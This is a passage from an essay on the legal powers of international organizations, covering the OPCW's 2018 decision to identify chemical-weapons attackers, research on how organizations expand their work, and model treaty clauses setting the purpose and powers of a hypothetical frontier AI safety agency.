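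- Article VIII(37) gives the Secretariat the job of carrying out verification.
- Article VIII(40) requires the Secretariat to tell the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, about doubts over compliance that it could not resolve.
- Article IX(1) commits members to consult and cooperate through the OPCW or other international procedures, including those of the UN.
- Article XII(4) requires the Conference to bring especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.
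- Paragraph 26 of Part XI of the Verification Annex concerns reports on alleged use. It requires inspectors to include any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons.

The last provision is the most specific. The members echoed it when they told the Secretariat to identify perpetrators by reporting information "potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. But a weapon's origin does not establish who used it, because an army can lose a shell that someone else then fires. The annex shows that the drafters expected investigators to collect clues about responsibility, but it does not clearly require them to reach a conclusion.

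The supporters may find more help in a sentence of Article VIII(37) that the preamble omits. Besides verification, the Secretariat performs "those functions delegated to it by the Conference and the Executive Council". If reviewing compliance is the Conference's job, the Conference can ask the Secretariat to investigate for it.

The necessity argument for the OPCW is also fairly strong. The Convention prohibits the use of chemical weapons, and the Conference cannot review a member's compliance without knowing whether that member carried out an attack. In 1996, by contrast, the International Court of Justice thought the WHO would do the same health work whether or not nuclear weapons were lawful.

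### The objection that this needed an amendment

Russia's delegate argued after the vote that no OPCW organ had authority to assign responsibility for breaking the Convention. He said that only an amendment under Article XV could add this function, because members could not face obligations they had not accepted when they joined (Kalamanov, 2018, *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*). Ecuador similarly thought that any decision that might imply an amendment needed consensus.

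An amendment was not realistic because Syria or Russia alone could have blocked it. Under Article XV, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all members with none against, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. This explains why supporters called the decision an application of the existing treaty, but it does not prove them right. A difficult amendment rule also protects members who joined because they expected the treaty to stay as it was.

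The claim about new obligations is weaker. The decision set out what the Secretariat should investigate and imposed no penalty. Members already had a duty under Article VII(7) to cooperate with the OPCW in all its functions, and the Secretariat relied on that article in OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (2019). But this duty applies only to lawful functions, so it cannot show that the new function was lawful. If the function was lawful, the decision made that duty more demanding, because Syria now had to assist an inquiry into its own armed forces.

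Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW’s Conference of States Parties*, argues in more detail that the decision was ultra vires. He concedes that identifying attackers may not be inherently outside the OPCW's competence, because Article VIII(1) describes its tasks broadly. He mainly objects that the Conference gave the job to the wrong organ. In his view, the Secretariat has a technical and supporting role and must report doubts about compliance to the Executive Council, whereas the decision sent those doubts back to the Secretariat. He also argues that verification concerns the possession of chemical weapons, not their use.

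The argument about possession does not account for Part XI of the annex, which deals specifically with investigations of alleged use. The argument about organs is better, but he quotes the clause on delegated functions without explaining why it does not cover this function. He adds that the OPCW did not consider such a mechanism essential in earlier decades, citing Iraq in the early 1990s, but the Convention did not enter into force until 1997.

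He is more persuasive about safeguards. In the 1962 peacekeeping case, he notes, the UN General Assembly had authorized spending on particular operations. The OPCW's members, by contrast, handed over a continuing task without deciding what would happen if they thought one of the Secretariat's findings was wrong. Synergia Foundation's *OPCW* quotes India's representative, Venu Rajamony, who had raised a related concern, as warning that the proposal would give the Director-General "unprecedented and unchecked powers". The Secretariat does have to report regularly to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, but that duty doesn't give members a procedure for contesting a finding.

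### Did the OPCW take over the Security Council's job?

Kalamanov also argued that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states and that identifying the guilty party is an important part of that power. The complaint was plausible because many supporters openly described the decision as a response to the Council's failure to renew the Joint Investigative Mechanism. The American delegate reasoned that the OPCW could do such work alone because it had already done it for the joint body, but this evidence of technical ability does not establish that the OPCW had legal authority.

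Orakhelashvili accepts that finding out who is responsible is not in itself enforcement, so it is not inherently reserved to the Security Council. He still considers the OPCW's move an attempt to take over the Council's work without the Council's powers. The Council had ordered Syria to give the joint body access to places, people and documents, and the OPCW could not issue a comparable order.

The lack of power to compel is a good reason to expect a weaker investigation, but it does not make the investigation unlawful. The 1996 argument about the division of work within the UN system does not apply easily here, because chemical weapons are the OPCW's whole subject. Under the Convention, the OPCW and the Security Council are also meant to work on the same cases, since the Conference must refer grave ones to the Council.

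On the text alone, the supporters have the better case, mainly because the Conference must review compliance and can delegate functions. The vote adds less support because it did not show clear general agreement among the members. No court has ruled on the question.

### What the investigators have done since 2018

The opponents next tried to limit the new task through votes and budgets. In November 2018 a proposal to curb it failed by 82 votes to 30, according to The Moscow Times (2018). Members then prepared to vote for the first time on the OPCW's budget, which they had usually approved by consensus. Russia complained that the budget had grown by €4 million to pay for the new work. The Secretariat planned to raise a further €1.3 million from voluntary contributions for 2019. Al-Bab (2020), a website on Middle Eastern politics, reported that Russia also tried to delay the start of the investigations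 and opposed the 2020 budget.

The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019, a year after the vote. The Fact-Finding Mission had by then identified at least 39 incidents of certain or likely use of chemical weapons since April 2014, and the Joint Investigative Mechanism had assigned responsibility for six. The team chose nine of the remaining incidents for its initial list, based partly on the number of casualties and the prospects of finding more evidence.

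In its first report (OPCW, 2020), the team concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, as Masterson (2020) describes in *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*. It then reported on Saraqib in 2021, Douma in 2023, Marea in 2024 and Kafr Zeita in January 2026. According to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), the team has attributed six of the seven incidents to the forces of former president Bashar al-Assad. The team attributed the Marea attack to the Islamic State group.

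In its report on Kafr Zeita (OPCW, 2026), the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine near a hospital on 1 October 2016. The gas injured 35 people the team could name and affected dozens more. The team reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples.

The team says that it only establishes facts, and that it leaves decisions about criminal guilt and final findings that a state has broken the Convention to courts and the OPCW's political organs. This answers part of Russia's objection, because the Secretariat does not formally judge any member. But a finding that a state's helicopter dropped chlorine leaves the political organs little doubt about compliance, and they have acted on such findings. After the first report, the Executive Council adopted a decision that addressed Syria's possession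 and use of chemical weapons, as HSToday reported. In April 2021, the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote and to hold office in the OPCW.

For its first five years the team had no access to Syria, despite members' general duty to cooperate. After Assad fled in December 2024, the new government acknowledged the Secretariat's mandates, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026), and a member of the team entered the country for the first time in February 2025. The Kafr Zeita investigation was the first in which Syria cooperated. Jeles (2026), in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, reported for Syria's state news agency that the government handed the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the old programme in October 2026.

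Syria voted against the decision in 2018 but now helps the investigators, which strengthens the argument that members have come to accept the new task. The argument remains inconclusive because Russia still objects. In October 2025, its representative again told the Executive Council that identifying who used chemical weapons goes beyond the Convention, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025).

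### Comparing the two routes

| | IAEA: a new protocol with each state | OPCW: a majority decision |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Six years from the discovery in Iraq to an approved model, then years more for states to join | Eight months from the veto to the vote, and less than two years more to the first report |
| Consent | Binds only the states that conclude a protocol | Applied to Syria although Syria voted against it |
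| Legitimacy | A state that has joined can hardly deny that inspectors have the powers in its protocol | Russia still calls the task unlawful |
| Cost | Weaker inspection powers in states that stay out | Repeated disputes over money, and five years without access to Syria |

The OPCW's route was faster partly because it required less of governments. Its members told the organization's staff to gather evidence and publish conclusions, which the staff could do from The Hague with witnesses, samples and satellite images. The IAEA wanted governments to open more of their territory to inspectors. A majority vote can redirect an organization's staff and money, but the OPCW's experience in Syria shows that it does not make a government let investigators in.

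The IAEA's method of adding powers through an optional protocol would also have failed in Syria. A protocol on identifying attackers would have bound only the states that accepted it, and Assad's government had good reason to refuse. Optional protocols work better for routine inspections, which many governments accept to show their neighbours that they have nothing to hide.

Both choices had drawbacks. The IAEA spent years negotiating and still lacks the protocol's powers in some states. The OPCW avoided that delay but ended a habit of consensus that had made adopting its budget routine, and it came to depend more on voluntary funding. By March 2026, its trust fund for all its missions in Syria had received contributions and pledges of €64 million under agreements with 28 states and the European Union.

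The IAEA combined the two routes by starting the Part 1 measures while states were still negotiating Part 2. An AI agency could likewise start analysing published models under its existing treaty while it asked states for a right to enter data centres. This would work only if the agency classified its measures honestly. If it called compulsory entry a mere improvement in method, it would invite the kind of dispute that the OPCW has faced since 2018.

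### When organizations take up climate change and AI

Most growth in an organization's work involves no protocol or special session. For example, managers may advertise for a climate economist, and a few years later the organization has a climate programme. In *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, Qi Liu, a doctoral researcher at Harvard, measures this kind of growth using 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organizations for the years 2007 to 2024. Liu also interviewed 14 people who had worked in 11 organizations.

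Liu classified 3,106 job advertisements by hand and trained a language model to sort the rest into 27 subjects. A job that covers three subjects counts as one third for each. Averaging these shares across an organization's advertisements shows how it divides its new staff's work. About 60 per cent of the IAEA's work falls under energy, and the rest includes health, the environment and agriculture. The IAEA asked for fresh consent to widen its inspections, but it did not hold any comparable negotiation to help farmers develop new seeds with nuclear techniques.

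Liu studied what makes organizations take up a new subject by comparing them before and after two events, the Paris climate negotiations of 2015 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The study covers organizations whose main field was not the new subject. Liu used a control group of organizations whose work had little to do with that subject to estimate how hiring would have changed without the event. The control group for AI contains 24 bodies, including the UN's joint programme on HIV/AIDS.

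Liu then divided the other organizations by whether their leading member, the one with the largest economy, had become more interested in the subject. Liu measured this by whether the member mentioned the subject more often in its speeches to the UN General Assembly. Where the leading member became more interested in AI, the share of new jobs devoted to AI and telecommunications rose by about 23.7 percentage points relative to the control group. For climate the increase was about 27.5 points, which Liu translates into an average of 121 extra climate staff in each of 43 organizations. Where the leading member did not become more interested, Liu found no significant change in either field.

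The effect also seems to work in reverse. After Donald Trump was elected US president in November 2016, the climate share of new jobs fell by about 26 points in development organizations led by the United States, compared with organizations led by other states. The fall across all US-led organizations was about 9 points and not statistically significant.

Liu concludes that officials widen an organization's work on their own initiative, but only in directions that its most powerful member favours. In the interviews, staff described senior officials who anticipated what the leading member would value and acted first. Liu also tested whether organizations took on climate work because governments paid for it, using records of contributions that donors had earmarked for particular purposes at 90 organizations. Increases in earmarked climate funding did not predict more climate hiring in the following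 year.

The climate results support this conclusion better than the AI results do. Few advertisements dealt explicitly with AI, so Liu combined AI with telecommunications. AI alone accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of job content across all organizations, so much of the 23.7-point rise probably reflects general digital work. Liu also treated the United States, China and Indonesia as exceptions, classing them as uninterested in governing AI through international organizations generally, although all three mentioned it in their speeches. This may be a fair reading of their policies, but the United States has the world's largest economy and therefore leads every organization it belongs to, so its classification decides where many organizations fall in the comparison. Liu's examples of organizations that expanded into AI are mostly European, such as the European Investment Bank and the European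 Banking Authority, and the European Union was writing its own AI law at the time. Liu reports that leaving out the European Commission does not change the result.

The study's own examples also suggest that organizations do not simply follow their leading member, which may want more work on a subject but object to a particular organization doing it. In 2023 the Biden administration supported international work on climate, yet a senior Treasury official said that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) "should not be experts on climate issues". Staff told Liu that the United States had warned the ILO against climate work unrelated to labour and had resisted an IMF role in vaccines because it was too far from the Fund's mandate.

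### What is left for the law to explain

Those American warnings are informal versions of the principle of speciality. ILO officials depended on American support, so they had reason to heed a warning to keep to labour even without a court ruling. A smaller member with the same complaint has much less influence over the staff and so has more use for a legal rule that applies regardless of a state's size.

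Liu's findings explain when an organization becomes active in a field, but not whether it has the legal power to act there. Hiring an AI specialist requires no power over anyone outside the organization. The specialist can write reports for years before anyone questions the organization's competence, and may never do anything a state objects to. Legal limits matter most when the organization wants to enter a building, name an offender or give an order. A government then has a reason to ask for the legal basis, and the leading member's support does not provide one. The OPCW had American support in 2018 and still had to find articles in the Convention on which to base its action.

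The law also explains the form that expansion takes. Political support alone would not explain why the IAEA's secretariat put environmental sampling in one part of its programme and access to uranium mines in another. Liu's account also doesn't cover every attempt to widen an organization's work. The WHO's members made their nuclear weapons request despite American objections and lost on legal grounds.

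An organization's activity can also shrink while its mandate stays the same. When US-led development organizations advertised fewer climate jobs after 2016, their founding treaties did not change, and managers could return to the subject later without new authority. A former IMF leader told Liu that the IMF's mandate had not changed either, only the view of which subjects matter to the wider economy. An AI agency with a broadly worded purpose could likewise narrow or widen its work without a treaty change, and its most powerful member would have considerable influence over those choices.

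## Writing the purpose and the powers of an AI agency

A powerful member will always influence what an agency's staff work on, but drafters can decide how much the treaty leaves open to influence. They do this mainly through the purpose clause, the list of functions, the express powers, and any clause on unlisted powers. It makes sense to write them in that order, since courts look to the purpose and functions to decide whether an organization has an unstated power.

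### A narrow or a broad purpose

Proposals for AI agencies differ widely in the purpose they give the agency. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* argues for a body whose only purpose would be to prevent global catastrophes from advanced AI. It leaves out privacy, bias and market regulation because states with different political values are unlikely to agree on them. Legal scholar Jianyun Huang's *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) proposes a much broader body that would set safety standards for civilian AI, check compliance, transfer technology to developing countries and run a shared pool of computing power. Huang calls this body WAICO, but the design is Huang's own proposal and does not describe the terms of WAICO's treaty.

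The table compares a narrow purpose clause with a broad one and shows what an interpreter would probably conclude from each if the rest of the treaty did not settle the point.

| Activity | "Prevent mass-casualty harm from the most capable models" | "Promote safe and trustworthy AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a leading model helps people make biological weapons | Inside | Inside |
| Setting rules against the theft of a leading model | Inside, because a thief could misuse it | Inside |
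| Testing a small model built only to design proteins | Doubtful, because it may not be among the "most capable" | Inside |
| Checking hiring software for bias | Outside | Inside |
| Setting privacy rules for chatbots | Outside | Probably inside, because people may not trust a system that leaks their data |
| Paying for computers in poorer countries | Outside | Arguable, if the money makes AI there safer |

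The narrow purpose keeps the agency out of many political disputes, but it also excludes some serious dangers. The protein model might help someone make a dangerous virus, and an AI-driven attack on banks could ruin a country without killing many people. Drafters who want the agency to deal with such cases have to include them explicitly, because a court is unlikely to read "mass-casualty" as "very serious".

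The verb in the purpose clause matters as well as the subject. An agency can promote trustworthy AI by publishing advice, so it would struggle to show that compulsory inspections are essential to that purpose. An agency that has to prevent mass killing has a better argument that it must examine the models itself. A narrow purpose may therefore support more intrusive powers than a broad one, although over fewer subjects. A government that worries about the agency spreading into new fields should prefer the narrow clause, but it can't rely on that clause to rule out inspections.

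Bayer's proposal also shows how hard it is to keep a purpose narrow. Bayer expects the organization to add branches for ethics, human rights and data governance over time, and says the organization's licensing system could help ensure the "ethical use" of advanced models. These are largely the subjects that Bayer leaves out at the start to win states' agreement. Under the reasoning of the 1996 WHO opinion, a body founded only to prevent catastrophes could not take up data governance in general just because its members found that useful. Drafters who expect such growth should provide a procedure for it, since states that joined for the narrow purpose would have good reason to object if the organization expanded by reinterpreting its mandate.

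### How to list the functions

Drafters can write a closed list of functions, an open list introduced by a word such as "including", or a list that ends with a catch-all. A closed list gives members the most certainty. An open list lets the agency take on any task that serves its purpose, so the purpose clause becomes almost the only limit. A catch-all falls between the two, depending on its wording. The WHO's constitution has a catch-all in Article 2(v), but in 1996 the International Court of Justice still found that the legality of using nuclear weapons was outside the scope of the WHO's activities.

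Even a closed list gives little certainty if its items are vague. States set up the International Seabed Authority mainly to deal with minerals, but Ardito (2021) argues that it could use two articles of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to oversee marine genetic resources (the genetic material of sea life). Article 145, on protecting the marine environment, gives this argument little support because it deals with harm from seabed mining. Article 143, on marine scientific research, helps more because it requires the Authority to promote research in the area it manages, without limiting that research to minerals.

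An AI treaty could have the same problem if it gave the agency the function of "supporting research on AI safety", because researchers study almost every use of AI under that name. A function such as "assessing whether the models covered by this treaty could cause mass-casualty harm" would be much harder to interpret broadly.

The functions clause should also set out which organ does what. The International Seabed Authority's *Mapping of the Mandates* (2022) lists a useful rule for this, Article 160(2)(n) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. If a matter is within the Authority's competence but the treaty does not give it to a particular organ, the Assembly decides which organ will deal with it. The Assembly's decision must respect the treaty's division of work among the organs. A rule like this lets members assign new work without widening the agency's competence. It might have narrowed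 the dispute over which OPCW organ could identify chemical attackers.

Drafters should also state whether a function belongs to the agency alone. A legal opinion from Pew Charitable Trusts (2025) addresses a disagreement over whether states may raise seabed mining in other international organizations. An AI agency would face this question more often because aviation, health and labour bodies all deal with AI in their own fields. A sentence stating that members may still raise AI in other organizations would avoid the disagreement.

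### Powers that need express words

The treaty should state every power that lets the agency enter a place, obtain confidential information, give a binding order or impose a penalty. The International Court of Justice's 1949 and 1954 opinions, which concerned the UN's own agents and staff, give little support for implying such powers. Governments are also more likely to comply when the agency uses a power they have read and accepted.

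The seabed treaty follows this approach. It allows the Authority some unstated powers but expressly states its power to inspect. Article 153(5), which the International Seabed Authority (2026) quoted in a court filing, lets the Authority inspect any installation that companies use for exploration or mining in "the Area", the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. This right covers a mining platform at sea but not the company's offices on land. An AI treaty that let inspectors enter only "data centres" would similarly leave out a laboratory where engineers keep copies of the model and its training records.

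The treaty should therefore list the places, records and models the agency may access. It should also specify which organ can order a training run to stop, what evidence that organ needs and how long the order lasts. Penalties need the most exact wording because members will otherwise disagree about whether a fine, a suspended vote or a public accusation is allowed.

Drafters also have to decide whom each power binds. In November 2023 Greenpeace activists protested around a ship working for Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a company with a contract to explore the seabed, and some boarded it. The Secretary-General of the International Seabed Authority (ISA) relied on Regulation 33 of the Authority's exploration rules to call on everyone nearby to stay at least 500 metres away (ISA, *The Secretary-General of the ISA takes immediate measures*). The Greenpeace ship sailed under the Dutch flag,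 and the Netherlands replied that Regulation 33 did not cover the protest and said it knew of no generally accepted standards for a zone that large (ISA, *Second report of the SG on the immediate measures*, 2024).

Nauru (2024), which sponsors the company, relied instead on the Authority's general duty to control seabed mining, but the protesters were not mining. Southern Fried Science's *What I'm watching for at this month's ISA meeting* raised the question of what authority the organization had over people who had no contract with it. A Dutch court dealt with the immediate problem by ordering the activists off the ship while upholding their right to protest at sea.

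An AI agency that licensed developers would face the same limit. Bayer proposes a register of application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other software uses a company's model. If a company broke the rules, the agency could remove it from the register or revoke its access keys. The agency wouldn't need to send inspectors to impose this penalty, but it works only on people who need a registered connection. Bayer acknowledges that users could turn to unregistered APIs or run models in private systems. Someone who has downloaded a model doesn't need an API. To reach such people, or the companies that rent out the computers, the treaty has to require members to regulate them under national law.

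A treaty can safely leave out routine powers. An agency with staff and a budget can sign contracts, hire people and settle employment disputes even if its treaty does not mention these powers. It can probably also claim compensation from a member that breaches a duty to keep the agency's inspectors safe. But drafters should write that duty into the treaty, because in 1949 the Court only assumed that one existed. They should also write in any immunity for inspectors, since immunity stops a national court from hearing a case it could otherwise hear.

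### The clause on unstated powers

If the treaty has no clause on unstated powers, the general doctrine of implied powers applies. The Court applied it generously to the UN in 1949 and strictly to the WHO in 1996, so neither the agency nor its members could predict with much confidence which powers it would allow the agency.

A general grant, such as "the agency may take all necessary action to achieve its purpose", favours the agency but still leaves judges to decide what is necessary. The wording "all action *it considers* necessary" would let the agency claim that the decision is its own. Drafters should avoid that wording unless they mean to give the agency that freedom.

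Article 157(2) of the Convention on the Law of the Sea is the best-known example of a bounded grant. States used almost the same wording again in a 1994 agreement that revised the seabed rules. In the text published by the United Nations, each phrase limits the Authority in a different way:

- The Authority's powers and functions are those "expressly conferred upon it by this Convention". This rules out Seyersted's theory of inherent powers.
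- It also has "incidental powers". The word suggests support for a task the Authority already has, much like the "subsidiary powers" of the 1996 opinion.
- These must be "consistent with this Convention", so the Authority cannot use an incidental power to avoid a restriction elsewhere in the treaty.
- They must be "implicit in and necessary for" its work. A power that would be useful but that the Authority can manage without fails the test, and so does a necessary power that has no basis in the text.
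- They must support the exercise of "those powers and functions". A broad statement of purpose is therefore not enough, although a stated function is.
- They apply only "with respect to activities in the Area". The Convention defines these activities as exploring for and exploiting seabed resources, which makes it harder to extend incidental powers to genetic research or fishing.

The clause excludes less than it seems to, because "necessary" is as open to argument here as in the general doctrine, and a broadly worded function can still support a broad incidental power. The clause also does not stop people from citing the general doctrine. In a paper that discusses requests for scientific data after a test of a mining machine, the International Seabed Authority (2024) cites the 1926 ILO opinion for the principle that organizations have implied competences where necessary.

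### The seabed dispute of 2026

Two mining companies tested the limits of the Authority's powers in 2026. In April 2025 the US government, which has not joined the Convention, ordered its agencies to help companies mine the international seabed under American law. A US subsidiary of The Metals Company then applied for American licences. Two other subsidiaries, NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML), already held exploration contracts with the Authority for some of the same areas. In July 2025 the Authority's Council asked for an inquiry into whether any contractors were at risk of breaking their contracts.

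The Authority wrote to all 21 contractors in January 2026, and all replied. NORI also objected that the Convention gave the Secretary-General no power to supervise contractors and called the letter ultra vires. In March the Authority sent NORI three further questions, including whether it had taken part in any activity that might help someone appropriate the seabed outside the Convention. In June NORI and TOML sued in the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS).

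The Authority argued that it had "broad express and implied powers" and cited the 1994 version of the incidental powers clause. But it did not need the clause to ask questions, because section 10.3 of the standard contract already allowed the Secretary-General to request additional information. According to the published ITLOS record, the companies' lawyer accepted at the hearing that the Authority had an "undoubted power to raise questions". The companies now complained mainly that the Authority had not explained its procedure or given them a fair chance to respond.

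On 18 July 2026, in *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority*, the ITLOS judges issued an order on temporary measures that unanimously required the Authority to respect due process. The Authority had to explain its procedure and questions so that NORI could answer properly. The judges did not suspend the inquiry. NORI had also claimed a right not to be subjected to acts beyond the Authority's powers (ultra vires acts), but the judges found it unnecessary to consider that claim at that stage.

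Antsygina notes in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* that the question of ultra vires acts remains open. Shortly after the order, the Council of the International Seabed Authority extended NORI's contract by five years. The Authority said in its *Statement on the Orders Delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* that it would continue to carry out its mandate.

The case suggests that an express power to ask for information is more useful in practice than a clause on incidental powers. NORI first denied that the Secretary-General could supervise it at all, but by the hearing the argument was mostly about fairness. According to *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the order suggests that effective regulation and fair procedure belong to the same legal system. A drafter can therefore put the duty to give reasons and time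 to reply in the same article as the power to ask.

The order also suggests that drafters should include a power to name companies publicly. ITLOS noted that the Authority's own Legal and Technical Commission had found no "express legal basis" for naming, in public documents, contractors whose replies were inadequate but who had not broken their contracts. Publishing a company's name can seriously harm it, even though doing so requires almost no resources from the organization.

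The Authority told the judges that they lacked jurisdiction because the complaints concerned its compliance powers and not "activities in the Area". This argument could cause it trouble later, because its incidental powers also apply only "with respect to activities in the Area". If checking compliance is not connected with those activities, the Authority can hardly claim an incidental power to do it. It could reply that it was describing the companies' complaint and not the inquiry itself, but the risk shows why drafters should check every place where a limiting phrase appears.

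### The case against a tight list

The best argument against bounded clauses is that drafters cannot predict the technology. States negotiated the seabed rules in the 1970s and early 1980s, when scientists knew little about the environmental risks of deep-sea mining. Many states now want to pause such mining, and lawyers have to work out from the old text whether the Authority could lawfully order a pause. AI is likely to change faster. Suppose a treaty allows inspections only in large data centres, and developers then learn to train dangerous models on thousands of ordinary computers in different countries. The agency's purpose would still cover this training, but it would have no power to inspect those computers. Getting that power from states could take years, as it did for the IAEA after Iraq.

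This is a serious objection, but a general grant would not fully answer it. Even a court that read "all necessary action" broadly would probably not let inspectors into private homes and offices on that basis, and few governments would admit them. A general grant mainly helps with acts that don't require anyone to obey the agency, such as buying a new model and testing it. A bounded grant can allow those acts too if it covers whatever is necessary for the agency's functions, not only what is necessary for its express powers.

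The remaining problem is new coercive powers. Drafters can reduce it by describing what inspectors need to reach rather than naming today's equipment. "Any place where a developer trains or keeps a covered model" will stay useful longer than "data centre", although it will worry more governments. Huang suggests starting with a framework convention and adding protocols as states come to agree. This leaves room for powers nobody has thought of yet, but it will be too slow in an emergency, so a treaty should include at least one temporary emergency power from the start.

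### Model clauses for a frontier AI safety agency

The following illustrative clauses are for a hypothetical agency and do not come from any existing treaty or draft. Negotiators would need to settle the numbers, and the treaty would have to define "covered model" separately.

> **Article 1: Purpose**
>
> The purpose of the Agency is to prevent covered models from causing mass-casualty harm, or from helping anyone to cause it, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control.
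>
> **Article 2: Functions**
>
> 1. The Agency shall:
>    (a) assess whether covered models could cause or help to cause such harm;
>    (b) set standards for the safety of covered models and their protection against theft;
>    (c) verify that members and developers meet those standards; and
>    (d) collect and share reports of dangerous incidents involving covered models.
> 2. The Assembly may give the Agency a further task by a vote of two-thirds of all members. The task must serve the purpose in Article 1 and be similar in kind to those in paragraph 1. The decision shall name the organ responsible and shall not create a new power over members or private persons.
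>
> **Article 3: Express powers**
>
> 1. The Secretariat may require a member to obtain from a developer the test results, training records and access to a covered model that the Agency needs for a function in Article 2(1). The Secretariat shall give its reasons and allow at least 30 days for a reply.
> 2. To verify compliance with the Agency's standards, inspectors may enter any place where a developer trains or keeps a covered model, after giving 48 hours' notice.
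> 3. If an assessment shows a serious and immediate risk of mass-casualty harm, the Council may, by a two-thirds vote, order a member to halt the training or release of a covered model for up to 90 days.
> 4. The Council may publish a finding that a member or developer has broken this treaty, after giving it a chance to respond. The Council may also suspend the vote of a member that disobeys an order under paragraph 3. The Agency may impose no other penalty.
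> 5. Each member shall pass the laws needed to give effect to these powers in its territory.
>
> **Article 4: Incidental powers**
>
> 1. The Agency has the incidental powers that are implicit in and necessary for its functions under Article 2 and its powers under Article 3.
> 2. An incidental power shall not allow the Agency, without consent, to enter a place, obtain confidential information, or impose a duty or penalty on a member or private person.

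Article 1 covers a person who uses a model to kill as well as a model that causes deaths by itself. The wording "Prevent mass-casualty harm from the most capable models" leaves it open to argument whether both are covered. If negotiators want the agency to test specialised systems, such as the protein model, the definition of "covered model" would have to include them.

Article 2(2) makes it hard to add new tasks. The OPCW's 2018 decision won 82 votes among 193 members and would have needed 129 under this rule. Supporters of a stronger agency may think this threshold is too high, since opponents could block a useful task by staying away. A lower threshold would be easier to defend here than in the OPCW's case because the Assembly cannot use this clause to create new powers over anyone.

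Article 3 is addressed mainly to members, because a treaty between states does not normally bind a company directly. If a member fails to pass the necessary laws, its national law may allow a company to refuse inspectors who have a right of entry under international law. The member would then be in breach of paragraph 5, and the Council could publish that finding.

Article 4(1) follows the seabed clause, but Article 4(2) adds that the agency cannot imply a coercive power, even if it needs one. The seabed clause, Article 157(2), has no such limit, so a member and the Authority can still argue about whether a coercive power is "necessary". Under the model clause, the agency could still hire staff, rent computers and test a model that a company offers it. But if a new danger called for a form of compulsion that Article 3 does not provide, the agency would have to ask its members for that power.

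## Writing the limits, the review and the amendment rules

Article 4(2) of the model treaty already expressly stops the agency from implying a power to compel anyone. Drafters can go further and exclude whole subjects. An exclusion binds an agency more firmly than silence, because implied powers cannot contradict the text and even Seyersted's inherent powers cannot override a prohibition. But someone still has to decide what the prohibition means, and people at the World Bank have argued about the word "political" for decades.

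### The World Bank's ban on politics

The World Bank lends to governments for development. Article IV, section 10 of the *IBRD Articles of Agreement*, the founding treaty of its main lending arm, forbids the Bank and its officers to interfere in a member's political affairs or to let a member's political character influence their decisions. It allows them to consider "only economic considerations".

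In the 1960s, the Bank relied on this ban to refuse the UN General Assembly's request that it stop helping South Africa, because of apartheid, and Portugal, because of its colonies. Ibrahim Shihata, later the Bank's General Counsel (its chief lawyer), described the dispute in a 1990 memorandum, now in the World Bank Group Archives' *PRDDR* folder. The UN's Legal Counsel had argued that the ban covered a member's internal politics but not its breaches of basic duties under the UN Charter. The Bank's reading prevailed, so an exclusion can protect an organization from outside pressure as well as restrain it.

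Shihata wrote the memorandum to address a newer question, whether the Bank could work on governance. In a 1989 study, Bank staff had traced Africa's development problems to a crisis of "governance", which they defined as the exercise of political power to manage a nation's affairs. Some colleagues wanted the Bank to take on governance directly, while others thought its credibility depended on staying out of politics. Shihata accepted that implied powers could expand the Bank's functions but not its purposes. Since no implied power could override the ban on political activity, he had to show that some governance work was economic.

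Under his test, the Bank may consider a political matter only if it has "direct and obvious" economic effects relevant to the Bank's work. Staff must clearly establish those effects, and minor ones are not enough. He also narrowed governance to "good order", meaning rules that people know in advance and institutions that apply them. The memorandum sorts the Bank's possible activities roughly as follows.

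| Economic enough for the Bank | Too political |
|---|---|
| Reforming a civil service so that it can carry out economic policy | Preferring one form of government to another |
| Helping a country improve its business laws and courts, at its request | Favouring a party or a candidate |
| Requiring proper accounts and audits | Passing on donor governments' political messages |
| Improving how a government plans its budget | Choosing the budget's priorities |

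Shihata's case is strongest for audits, because another article requires the Bank to make sure that borrowers use its loans economically and efficiently. It is weaker for courts and the civil service, since almost everything a government does affects investment. The limit then depends on the words "direct and obvious", which come from Shihata, not the treaty. States that want a bank to promote democracy can also write that into its founding treaty. They did so in 1990, when they founded the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development to support countries moving towards multiparty democracy and market economies.

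The Bank's work soon raised questions about the limits Shihata had set. In June 1995 several of its Executive Directors, who represent the members, noted that Bank documents contained more and more political statements and asked for another opinion, later published as *Prohibition of Political Activities in the Bank's Work* (2003). Philip Alston, a UN special rapporteur, describes what followed in *Extreme poverty and human rights* (2015). Shihata concluded in 1995 that the Bank could not normally promote political rights, but he left room for an exception if widespread violations of them had significant economic effects. In 2012 a successor, Anne-Marie Leroy, used his reasoning to approve work on criminal justice, because crime discourages investment and hurts the poor most. The Bank also took up corruption, money laundering and terrorist financing, but it still classed human rights as mainly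 political.

Alston calls this a double standard, since the argument for criminal justice work would also justify a human rights policy. He is right that the two are hard to separate, but a stricter lawyer could conclude from the same inconsistency that the Bank should have stayed out of criminal justice. Van Den Meerssche describes the move into governance as "competence creep" in *The evolving mandate of the world bank* (2017). A senior Bank lawyer said "We are doing political things every day" in a 2016 interview for Van Den Meerssche's *Performing the rule of law in international organizations* (2018).

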